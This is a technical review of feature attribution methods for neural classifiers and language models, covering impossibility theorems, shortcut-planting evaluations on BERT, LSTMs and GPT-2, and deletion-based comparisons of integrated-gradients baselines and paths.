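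Shapley values, which the Shapley–Shubik method computes, remain an alternative to integrated gradients because they average over many paths. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 0. The score of 0 for x₂ is consistent with the fact that lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 doesn't change the output. But setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so the score doesn't mean that x₂ is safe to delete.

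Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example in which they find integrated gradients more equitable than Shapley values. For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2) with a zero baseline, Shapley values split the output evenly, while integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to how many times each variable is multiplied in. Readers can infer little from these shares about the effect of deleting an input, however, because setting either variable to 0 makes the output 0.

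So the choice between the two methods depends on what the user wants to know. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and expect different reasonable properties to favour different methods in different settings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly concludes that every method of this type builds in assumptions about references, paths or perturbations, so anyone who publishes an attribution map should publish those assumptions with it.

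### The impossibility theorem

The functions above show that a map can fail to settle a question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can always happen for a broad class of models and questions. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linearity here means only that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the score its own function would give it.

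They treat the user's question, about how the output responds when one feature moves within a small distance δ of its present value, as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output does not respond, and the alternative that it responds in a particular way. The user sees the scores, knows the baseline and the input, and decides between the hypotheses using a rule that may be partly random.

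Two numbers measure the quality of the rule. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both take the worst case over all models for which the hypothesis in question holds. The theorem is that, for any decision rule based on the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \;\le\; 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

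A coin toss that ignores the scores already reaches this limit, with ½ for each, so in the worst case no way of reading the scores does better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions.

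The proof changes the model between the baseline and the interval the user is asking about. Suppose a model depends on one feature, the baseline is 0, the input is 1, the output at that input is 1, and the user asks about the interval from 0.9 to 1.1. By completeness, the feature's score is 1 minus the output at the baseline.

A model that is flat on this interval scores 0 if its output is also 1 at the baseline, and 1 if its output at the baseline is 0. A model that rises across the interval can also score 0, because its output can rise back to 1 as the input moves from 0.9 down to the baseline. A model that falls across the interval can score 1 if its output drops to 0 at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and that number as its score.

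This rules out two common readings of attribution scores. A score of zero does not imply that the output ignores small changes in the feature, and a positive score does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used Shapley values near zero to identify eligibility criteria with no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. The scores alone could not establish whether those criteria had an effect.

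A nonzero score proves only that the model responds to the feature somewhere on the path, because otherwise every slope in the average would be zero. For a word, that response might occur only at blends of the baseline and the input that don't correspond to any text.

The plain gradient does better than integrated gradients on one narrow question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, when the changes in a feature are small enough, the gradient can perfectly distinguish a model response below a given size from one at least twice as large. Integrated gradients can fail at this task because its score also depends on the model's behaviour far from the input. The same dependence lets it correct for saturation, where the model's output is flat near the input.

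### From the worst case to trained networks

A worst-case model may be unlike the networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with random functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable distributions of baselines, they find that the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases. With a single baseline at 0, the score is a − 1 and the slope is na − 1, so the signs disagree whenever a lies between 1/n and 1. That happens in about 15 per cent of draws for n = 2 and 30 per cent for n = 10.

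They then tested trained networks on five sets of tabular data (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age) and three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). The classifiers' average test accuracies ranged from 80 to 100 per cent. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and scored 20 test examples per network. Integrated gradients used 20 steps and two baselines, one of zeros and one with every feature at its minimum.

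To measure a network's actual behaviour, the researchers made 20 copies of each example and moved one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. One task, known as recourse, was to predict from the score whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. The other was to use the score to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive, with a cut-off at the 80th percentile. They used 40 decision thresholds for each network to measure the trade-off between false alarms and correct detections.

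In almost every experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing. The results are plotted as curves, with no summary number. On some tabular tasks, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) did much better. These three methods use only the model's behaviour near the input. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

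The decision rule may explain part of the poor result on recourse. The rule predicts that raising a feature helps if its score exceeds a threshold, but a score is a slope multiplied by the feature's difference from its baseline. In a linear model with a coefficient of 2, a feature one unit below its baseline scores −2, although raising it raises the output. The tabular features were centred, so a baseline of zeros represented average values and many features fell below it. Few if any can fall below a baseline of minimum values, and that baseline generally did better. A user who knew how far each feature was from its baseline, and in which direction, could correct the sign in a linear model, but not reliably in a nonlinear one.

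The image test was also severe, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten per image, and a single pixel presumably has only a tiny effect on a classifier.

### What the theorem means for words

None of the eight datasets contains text, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to words. It does apply to the numbers in an embedding, because they are continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to groups of features, and one token's embedding is such a group. But a small change to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any edit a writer could make. Bilodeau and colleagues also remark that a similar proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would include the words in a text, but they don't write it out. Someone would still have to define which words count as near one another.

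Users more often ask what happens if they delete a word or replace it with another. If deletion means moving the word's embedding to the baseline, the theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the baseline lies outside the region of interest. When only one word differs from the baseline, completeness gives the exact answer. When two or more words differ, the family F_c shows that a map can still fail. Replacing "charles" with "robert" raises another difficulty, because the path from the baseline to the original question need not pass near the new question.

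The worst case may be more realistic for text than it sounds. The proof relies on models that behave arbitrarily between the baseline and the input. In a language model, the points in between are blended embeddings, and training on real tokens does little to directly constrain how the model responds to them. Whether this distorts the attributions of trained models is an empirical question, better settled by experiments in which the important words are known.

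Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. To find out whether an output responds to a feature, the user tries random values of it and checks for a change larger than ε. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, n queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real response with probability

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

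With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect it 92 per cent of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. The guarantee also depends on knowing L, and a useful bound on L is hard to find for a large language model.

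For words, the queries can be simpler. A single query at (0, 1) distinguishes the three functions in the table. Replacing each word of a 100-word text once takes 100 runs of the model, which is no more than integrated gradients often needs. Testing every pair of words takes another 4,950 runs. The user must still choose a replacement for each word, so querying does not remove the baseline problem. But the result is an observed change in the model's output.

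### Models that agree while their maps differ

Research from 2025 and 2026 has widened the question to whether data or behaviour can determine an explanation at all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* warns of "explanatory multiplicity", in which two models with the same accuracy give contradictory attributions for the same input. Scores can differ greatly even when two models give almost the same output for every input. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 never changes the output by more than 0.001, but at (1, 1) with a zero baseline it changes the scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.5 and −0.5. Setting x₁ to 0 has practically the same effect in both models.

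The example is contrived, and it works because gradients measure how steep a function is, even where its output changes very little overall. As a remedy, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes building a fixed set of concepts, a fixed baseline and an additive structure into every model the training procedure can produce. This standardises how the scores are produced, though two training runs could still learn to rely on different concepts.

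Correlated features cause a related problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where completeness is a property of the ranking, not of the sum of the scores. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features. If "superb" and "masterpiece" tend to occur in the same film reviews, one classifier might rely mostly on the first word and a retrained version mostly on the second. Averaging over M models makes the ranking more stable, with variance proportional to 1/M, but the ranking then no longer separates features within a correlated group. This limit matters to someone who wants to use the scores to learn about film reviews. It matters less to someone auditing one deployed classifier, who only needs to know what that classifier does.

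In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite the impossibility theorem to support a more general conjecture that only simple functions allow useful explanations of this kind at every input. They start with all the functions the model could be, given its output on one input, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, a plain gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if the slopes and curvature are known to be low, or if the developer can vouch that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

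Their analysis concerns tabular data and the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients uses slopes along a whole path, so the results do not automatically apply to it. The results are consistent with the plain gradient's success in Bilodeau and colleagues' narrow test, since the slope at one point can describe the effect of tiny changes without determining how the function behaves elsewhere.

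Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that, for nearly linear models, the axioms of completeness, linearity and a zero score for unused features force the scores close to the gradient multiplied by the difference from the baseline. Their general bound requires that functions with nearly equal outputs get nearly equal scores, which the sine example shows integrated gradients does not guarantee. The argument for integrated gradients is more direct, because if the slopes barely change along the path, their average is close to the slope at the input. The map is then easy to interpret but adds little to the plain gradient.

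The ambiguity can remain even when researchers look inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an experiment on a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute "one or the other but not both". The researchers listed its sub-networks, kept those that computed the function on their own, and searched for logical operations that matched the units' activity. They found incompatible explanations of the same network that all met their standard for validity.

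## Experiments in which the important words are known

The proofs show how badly attribution maps can mislead, but not how often they do so on trained language models. Comparing methods doesn't show this either. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT sentiment classifier's prediction for a film-review sentence containing the word "eastwood". The L2 norm of the plain gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier judges films by the names in their reviews could find evidence for or against this by switching methods.

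In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post about the same study, Filippova and Ebert (2022) put LIME in the middle as well, so either its settings differed or one of the two captions is wrong. Nobody can tell which map is right without knowing which words the classifier relies on.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on tokens that the researchers had chosen. Such a classifier uses a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training data but that the developer would not want the model to use. For example, BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of a review that contains a rating such as "7 / 10".

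To plant a shortcut, the researchers add new tokens to the model's vocabulary, so that no original text contains them. They then copy random training examples, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label by a rule, whatever the text says. They used three rules:

- Single token: one special token fixes the label as 0, and another fixes it as 1.
- Token in context: the same two tokens fix the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
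- Ordered pair: both tokens must be present, and whichever comes first fixes the label.

Filippova and Ebert call the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". Under the ordered-pair rule, the positive sentence "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0, for negative. If only "zeroa" is added, the sentence keeps its original label of 1.

The planted examples make each training set 20 per cent larger. For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, the researchers also inserted lone special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels. A lone token therefore doesn't predict the label, and the model can't treat every text with a special token as a planted example.

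They did this for three English datasets with two classes each. SST2 contains film-review texts of about 20 tokens, and IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9 per cent of them toxic, and a single phrase can make a comment toxic. For each of the nine combinations of dataset and rule, the researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time.

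### Checking that the model uses it

A planted token is known to be important only if the model has learned the rule. Bastings and colleagues tested this on texts that all contained a shortcut. Models trained on the planted data classified over 99.9 per cent of these texts correctly on average, and never less than 99.7 per cent. Models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, the chance rate, so the rest of the text could not have revealed the label. Training on the planted data lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three rules. The attribution results were also very similar on a test set in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label.

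The check is weaker for the rules that use a pair. Every test text contains the whole pattern, so a model that didn't use the context token, or used only which special token came first, would also reach 100 per cent. The lone tokens in the training data encourage the model to use both, but these accuracy figures don't show that it does.

The researchers judged each method by two measures, precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that appear among the top k scores, where k is the number planted. For a single token, this is the fraction of texts in which the method ranks that token first. For a pair, a precision of 0.5 can mean that the method always finds one token and always misses the other. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. For single tokens in the LSTM results, random scores gave a precision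 of 0.06 and a mean rank of 11 on SST2, and a precision of 0.00 and a mean rank of 120 on IMDB.

### Integrated gradients on BERT

The table gives the precision that Bastings and colleagues measured on BERT, with the logit as the target. The integrated gradients columns use 100 steps, and the last column gives the L2 norm of the plain gradient.

| Dataset and rule | Zero baseline | Mask baseline | Pad baseline | Norm of plain gradient |
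|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
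| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The mask baseline is best or joint best in eight rows, but no baseline is best in every row. The pad baseline ranks first for single tokens in SST2 but drops to 0.14 for ordered pairs in the same dataset, where random scores reach about 0.10. A developer who tested the baselines only on single tokens might well choose padding and then miss most of the pairs.

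The mask baseline's lead fits the argument that the mask token best represents an unknown word in BERT. But integrated gradients with this baseline found only about half to 70 per cent of the planted tokens in eight of the nine rows. LIME, using 3,000 altered copies of each text, matched or beat it in every row. LIME replaces words with a substitute token, and it usually did better with BERT's unknown token than with the mask. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning on the task trains the unknown token but never uses the mask. They did not try the unknown token as a baseline for integrated gradients on BERT.

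Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine rows, to two decimal places. Layer normalisation should cause this when the path scales BERT's whole input vector.

The mean ranks suggest that the sign of the scores is part of the problem. For single tokens in IMDB, the zero baseline puts the planted token first in 59 per cent of texts, yet the token's mean rank is 105. To produce that mean, its rank in the other texts must average about 255, which is roughly the length of a whole review and well below the middle rank of about 120. Single tokens in SST2 and Toxicity follow the same pattern. The planted token seems to get one of the largest scores in absolute value in nearly every text, but the score is often negative when it should be positive. "Eastwood" may be a similar case, since the norm of the gradient ranked it first and gradient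 times input ranked it last.

The norm of the plain gradient, which cannot have the wrong sign, reached a precision of 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine rows and never fell below 0.87. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the signed numbers in each token's gradient instead of taking the norm, precision fell to between 0.38 and 0.45. They point out that Pezeshkpour and colleagues had averaged in this way in an earlier study and found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

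For integrated gradients, Bastings and colleagues always summed the signed values. Their comparison with the plain gradient therefore changes both the method and the way of reducing a row of numbers to one score. The results are strong evidence against using integrated gradients with signed sums to find shortcuts in BERT, but weaker evidence against averaging gradients along a path. Taking a norm also has a drawback, because it discards the sign.

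Bastings and colleagues offer a different explanation for the plain gradient's success. They suspect, but did not test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, make the gradients less noisy.

### Steps, logits and probabilities

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 barely changed most results, and extra steps can't correct for an unsuitable baseline. The clearest improvements came with the mask baseline, the probability as target and the token-in-context rule, where precision on BERT rose from 0.37 to 0.48 for SST2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 for IMDB.

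The target mattered much more. With the mask baseline, switching from the logit to the probability lowered precision for single tokens from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2, from 0.99 to 0.80 on IMDB and from 0.69 to 0.27 on Toxicity. For the plain gradient and gradient times input, the switch made little or no difference.

The chain rule accounts for this. These classifiers compute one logit f and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ, so

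$$\frac{\partial \sigma(f)}{\partial x_i} = \sigma(f)\,\big(1-\sigma(f)\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the probability p is the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p). At any one input, this factor is the same for every token, so it can't change their ranking. Along a path it varies, from 0.25 where p is 0.5 to about 0.01 where p is 0.99. Integrated gradients on the probability therefore depends mostly on the blended inputs about which the model is undecided, whereas integrated gradients on the logit weights every point equally. The zero baseline on BERT gave the same precision with either target, as one would expect if the output hardly changes along the path.

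### The LSTM reverses the advice

On the LSTM, integrated gradients with a zero baseline worked well. With the logit as target, its precision was 0.99 or 1.00 for single tokens in all three datasets and 0.95 for both pair rules in Toxicity. On those two rules, the unknown-token baseline scored 0.71 and 0.78, and the pad baseline 0.68 and 0.67. No baseline was best on every task for the LSTM either. For the token-in-context rule in SST2, the unknown-token baseline had the highest precision, 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the zero baseline.

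The plain gradient norm, which was very reliable on BERT, fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 for every pair rule, about what a method would get by finding one token of each pair. For single tokens in Toxicity, it reached only 0.37.

Averaging slopes along the path also changed the results on the LSTM, improving some and worsening others. For the token-in-context rule in IMDB, gradient times input scored 0.35 and integrated gradients from zero scored 0.67. Integrated gradients also did better on both pair rules in Toxicity, but slightly worse on the other three pair tasks. On ordered pairs in SST2, for example, it scored 0.83 and gradient times input scored 0.92.

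Precision does not measure how far down the list the missed tokens are. In IMDB, integrated gradients found 67 per cent of the tokens for the token-in-context rule, but the mean rank was 118. A developer reading down the list would often have had to go through at least half the review to find the second token.

Bastings and colleagues recommend using the norm of the plain gradient to find simple token patterns in BERT. The LSTM results show why this advice needs retesting on other kinds of model.

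### How far the results carry

All these figures come from a single training run and one saved copy of each model. A gap as small as that between 0.71 and 0.79 might disappear in a second run, but the fall from 0.79 to 0.14 is less likely to be due to chance. The study covers only English texts with two possible labels.

The planted tokens are also unlike ordinary words. Each is a single entry in the vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a tokeniser splits an important word into pieces. The model learned their embeddings from the planted data alone, whereas a name like "eastwood" already has associations from pre-training. A planted rule also always determines the label, which real correlations rarely do.

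In another test with known answers, Hao (2020) used LSTMs that follow known rules on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) says this design gives stronger guarantees about what the model does, and describes faithfulness tests for language as under-explored. Bastings and colleagues object that findings from such models may not hold for real data.

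For *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,610 sentences of ordinary words in female, male and non-binary versions that differ only in their gendered words. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". They then trained BERT to tell the versions apart, so an attribution map should highlight the words that changed. But this standard comes from the data, and the model may rely on other words. If BERT's pre-training has led it to associate "heart" with women, a map that highlights "heart" could describe the model faithfully and still score lower.

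### Tests on generative models

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) appear to come closest to a repetition on a decoder-only model, which predicts each token from those before it. They planted actors' names in film reviews, with one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the study doesn't test current models.

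When the names appeared in only 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, replacing the original actor with the "negative" one reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 84 to 54 per cent. Using the "positive" actor instead reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 per cent. The model used the names, but it still classified many of these reviews correctly, so the name may not be the most important part of any particular review.

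Eshuijs and colleagues therefore asked the looser question of whether a method gives the planted name a larger score than a random name in the same review. They tested 1,000 positive reviews with each kind of name. Most names span several tokens, so the researchers took either the sum or the maximum of the token scores and ignored the sign. Integrated gradients separated the two kinds of name less well than both LIME and a new method that traces the output of attention heads back to the tokens. This held across planting frequencies, and the choice between sum and maximum had little effect.

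The new method had an advantage because its designers built it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same planted names. They also don't state which baseline they used for integrated gradients. On BERT, changing the baseline could move precision from 0.28 to 0.99 for the same dataset and rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor result comes from integrated gradients itself.

In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six larger generative models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families. Most of the worked examples in each prompt fit two rules, and the important words are in the one example that shows which rule is correct. "aa → aaaa" fits both doubling the letters and adding two, but "vvv → vvvvv" fits only adding two. The researchers fine-tuned the models on such tasks, kept only the questions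 the models answered correctly, and added up the token scores within each example. A good method should give the deciding example the highest total, or at least the second highest.

Integrated gradients did worst of the three gradient-based methods on all six tasks, and the plain gradient's norm usually did best. But the comparison was uneven, because the target for integrated gradients was only the probability of the right answer. For the other methods, the target was that probability minus the probability of the answer the wrong rule would give, which focuses the scores on the choice between the rules.

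Ye and colleagues used a zero baseline in their main experiments. They also tried a padding baseline on the smallest Gemma-2 model, where zero did better throughout. They say Bastings and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two on BERT, but in the table above, padding is ahead by 0.50 for single tokens in SST2 and behind by 0.31 for single tokens in IMDB.

*Jacobian Scopes* offers a possible reason for the weak results, based on one example. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave the prompt's early tokens so much weight that they obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. The paper attributes this to large gradients near the baseline, where the blended embeddings are least like real text. But the choice of "Columbia" as the decisive word rests only on the prompt's meaning, since the example has no planted rule to confirm it.

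Ye and colleagues' known answers are also less certain than they look. Without the deciding example, the smallest Gemma-2 model mostly applied one rule by default. In a task where the answer was either the letter in a fixed position or the odd one out, the model without that example was right 98 per cent of the time when the position rule was correct and 0.5 per cent of the time when the odd-one-out rule was correct. So in about half the questions it could have reached the right answer without the deciding example, and a low score for that example might be faithful. Even removing the examples one by one and measuring the change in the answer's probability ranked the deciding example first in only 56 per cent of cases on this task, compared with 92 per cent on the task of adding or multiplying letters, where the model relied less heavily on one rule.

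## Tests that remove words to compare baselines and paths

A planted shortcut gives a known correct attribution only for a model trained to use it. For other models, researchers usually compare attribution maps by removing words and measuring how the output changes. The main comparisons of baselines and paths for text classifiers use three such measures. Their results depend a good deal on how the tester removes the words.

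### Log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for a text x. The tester takes the words with the highest scores, usually the top 20 per cent, and makes three altered texts. In x_pad, padding replaces the top words. In x_del, the top words are missing altogether. In x_top, only the top words remain. Sanyal and Ren, whose set-up later studies largely copy, use these measures, each averaged over many texts:

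$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p(x_{\text{pad}})}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\text{del}}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_{\text{top}})$$

Suppose a model gives a ten-word review a probability of 0.90 for "positive". Replacing the two top words with padding lowers this to 0.30, deleting them lowers it to 0.45, and keeping only those two gives 0.80. The log-odds score is ln(0.30/0.90) = −1.10, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good map has a strongly negative log-odds score, high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the score measures how much the probability drops when only the top words are kept.

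Despite its name, the log-odds score compares probabilities, not odds. Its logarithm gives extreme cases a lot of weight. A text whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.001 contributes −6.8, about six times as much as the review above, but its comprehensiveness of 0.90 is only twice the review's.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results for the same word. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", and either is enough for a positive prediction. Keeping only "superb" preserves the output, so its sufficiency is perfect, but deleting it changes nothing because "masterpiece" remains, so its comprehensiveness is zero.

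### A path near real words

Sanyal and Ren developed discretized integrated gradients because the blends on a straight path can lie far from any real word's embedding. Their method builds a bent path for each word, working back from the word to the baseline:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. A "greedy" rule takes the neighbour that step 3 would move least. An alternative rule takes the one with the most coordinates already between the word and the baseline.
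3. Adjust the anchor so that all its coordinates lie between those of the word and the baseline. Any coordinate outside that range is reset to the word's own value, moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline.
4. Treat the anchor as the new starting word, and repeat until the path has m points.

If a word is at (2, 1), the baseline is at (0, 0) and m = 10, an anchor at (1.5, 1.4) keeps its first coordinate, but its second is out of range and becomes 0.9. The path therefore goes through (1.5, 0.9), near a real word but not on it. The program multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next point and adds up the products.

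The adjustment in step 3 limits how realistic the path can be. In tests of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences from SST2, the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word was 0.344 on the straight path and about 0.23 on this path.

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT trained differently) on three sets of film reviews (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes). They used padding as the baseline throughout. The better of the two bent paths beat ordinary integrated gradients on log-odds in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on SST2, log-odds improved from −0.950 to −1.259, and the greedy version raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310 and lowered sufficiency from 0.275 to 0.237.

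The evidence that closeness to real words produced these gains is weaker. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the log-odds score for DistilBERT on IMDB still improved from −0.446 to −0.834, close to the −0.878 achieved by the best of the designed paths. They also correlated log-odds with distance from real words and found an average correlation of 0.32. But each correlation uses only three methods, and the values range from 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST2 to −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDB.

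The results also depend on the 20 per cent cut-off. On SST2, the bent and straight paths did equally well on log-odds when only the top 5 per cent of words were replaced, and the bent path did better as that share grew. A user who reads only the one or two brightest words in a map may therefore gain nothing from the bent path.

### Moving one word at a time

On a straight path, every word moves away from the baseline at once, so the model sees "not" and "good" as half-formed words at the same time. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, keeps every other word at its real embedding and moves only the word being scored. If x^(i) is the text with the mask token in place of word i, the score of coordinate j of that word is

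$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = \big(x_{ij} - x^{(i)}_{ij}\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,(x - x^{(i)})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

Completeness now holds for each word separately. Adding up a word's coordinates gives

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F\big(x^{(i)}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the fall in output when the mask replaces word i. Measuring it for every word in a text of N words takes N + 1 runs of the model and no gradients. Sequential integrated gradients with 50 steps takes 50N forward and backward passes to approximate the same numbers. Enguehard then divides all the scores in a text by a common factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

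The sequential method distinguishes the three functions that had identical maps under ordinary integrated gradients. It gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and 1 when the output needs both words, ½ and ½ when each counts half, and 0 and 0 when either is enough. Each score equals the fall in output from setting that word alone to 0. But the scores add up to 2, 1 and 0, although the output rises by 1 each time.

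Enguehard reads the method's good results as a sign that interpolated sentences should keep the meaning of the original. A simpler possible explanation is that the method's scores and the tests measure almost the same thing. The method scores each word by the effect of masking it, and the tests measure the effect of removing several such words together.

### Separating the path from the baseline

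Enguehard tested the same models on the same datasets as Sanyal and Ren, once with padding as the baseline and once with the mask token. This separates the effects of the two changes. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, pad | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, pad | Sufficiency, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.194 | 0.386 | 0.278 | 0.205 |
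| Discretized (greedy) | 0.245 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.238 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.413 | 0.181 | 0.165 |

With the straight path, switching the baseline from padding to the mask raises comprehensiveness by 0.19. Keeping the padding baseline and switching to the discretized path raises it by only 0.05. The discretized path has higher comprehensiveness than the straight one in all nine combinations with padding, but lower in all nine with the mask. Enguehard concludes that this undermines the case for keeping the path near real words.

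The sequential method improves on ordinary integrated gradients by 0.20 with padding but only 0.03 with the mask. It depends less on the baseline because every other word stays real, so the model never processes a text made mostly of padding. The baseline still affects its results, however. For RoBERTa on IMDB, its comprehensiveness was 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with the mask, and ordinary integrated gradients with the mask did better, at 0.441.

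These averages come from single runs, and repeated runs can differ by as much as the methods do. For ordinary integrated gradients with padding on RoBERTa and IMDB, Sanyal and Ren report a log-odds score of −0.733 and Enguehard −0.499. This was the only combination where the bent path did not do better in the original study, but it did do better in Enguehard's runs.

The sequential method's running time grows with the length of the text. On SST2, where sentences average about 25 words, ten steps per word took about as long as 250 steps of ordinary integrated gradients. The sequential method still gave higher comprehensiveness on BERT (0.373 compared with 0.352). On 2,000 IMDB reviews, Enguehard's computation took around five days for BERT.

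### Evenly spaced points and a new baseline

The discretized path can also drift away from the straight line between word and baseline, and its points can bunch together, because each anchor is the starting point for the next search. To address this, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, first place evenly spaced points on the line. They then look for an anchor word near each point and adjust the anchor's coordinates as Sanyal and Ren do.

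For DistilBERT on SST2, Sinha Roy and Kundu report a log-odds score of −1.653, comprehensiveness of 0.389 and sufficiency of 0.165 for their method. All three are better than those they report for the straight path (−0.950, 0.248 and 0.275) and the earlier bent path (−1.229, 0.301 and 0.238). But their method uses the mask as its baseline, while the straight-path figures are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. The comparison therefore changes both the path and the baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu report no run of their method with padding.

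Enguehard's results suggest that the baseline could account for the whole gain. Sinha Roy and Kundu tested DistilBERT and BERT on the three film-review datasets. In all six combinations, Enguehard reported higher comprehensiveness for ordinary integrated gradients with the mask than they did for the new path. For DistilBERT on SST2, the scores were 0.445 and 0.389. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different code and, for IMDB, different samples of reviews. However, their scores for the straight path with padding on DistilBERT and SST2 are nearly the same, at 0.248 and 0.251.

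The new method did slightly better than the other two on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are spans of a given passage. Its comprehensiveness for the start of the answer was 0.742, compared with 0.732 for the straight path and 0.724 for the earlier bent path.

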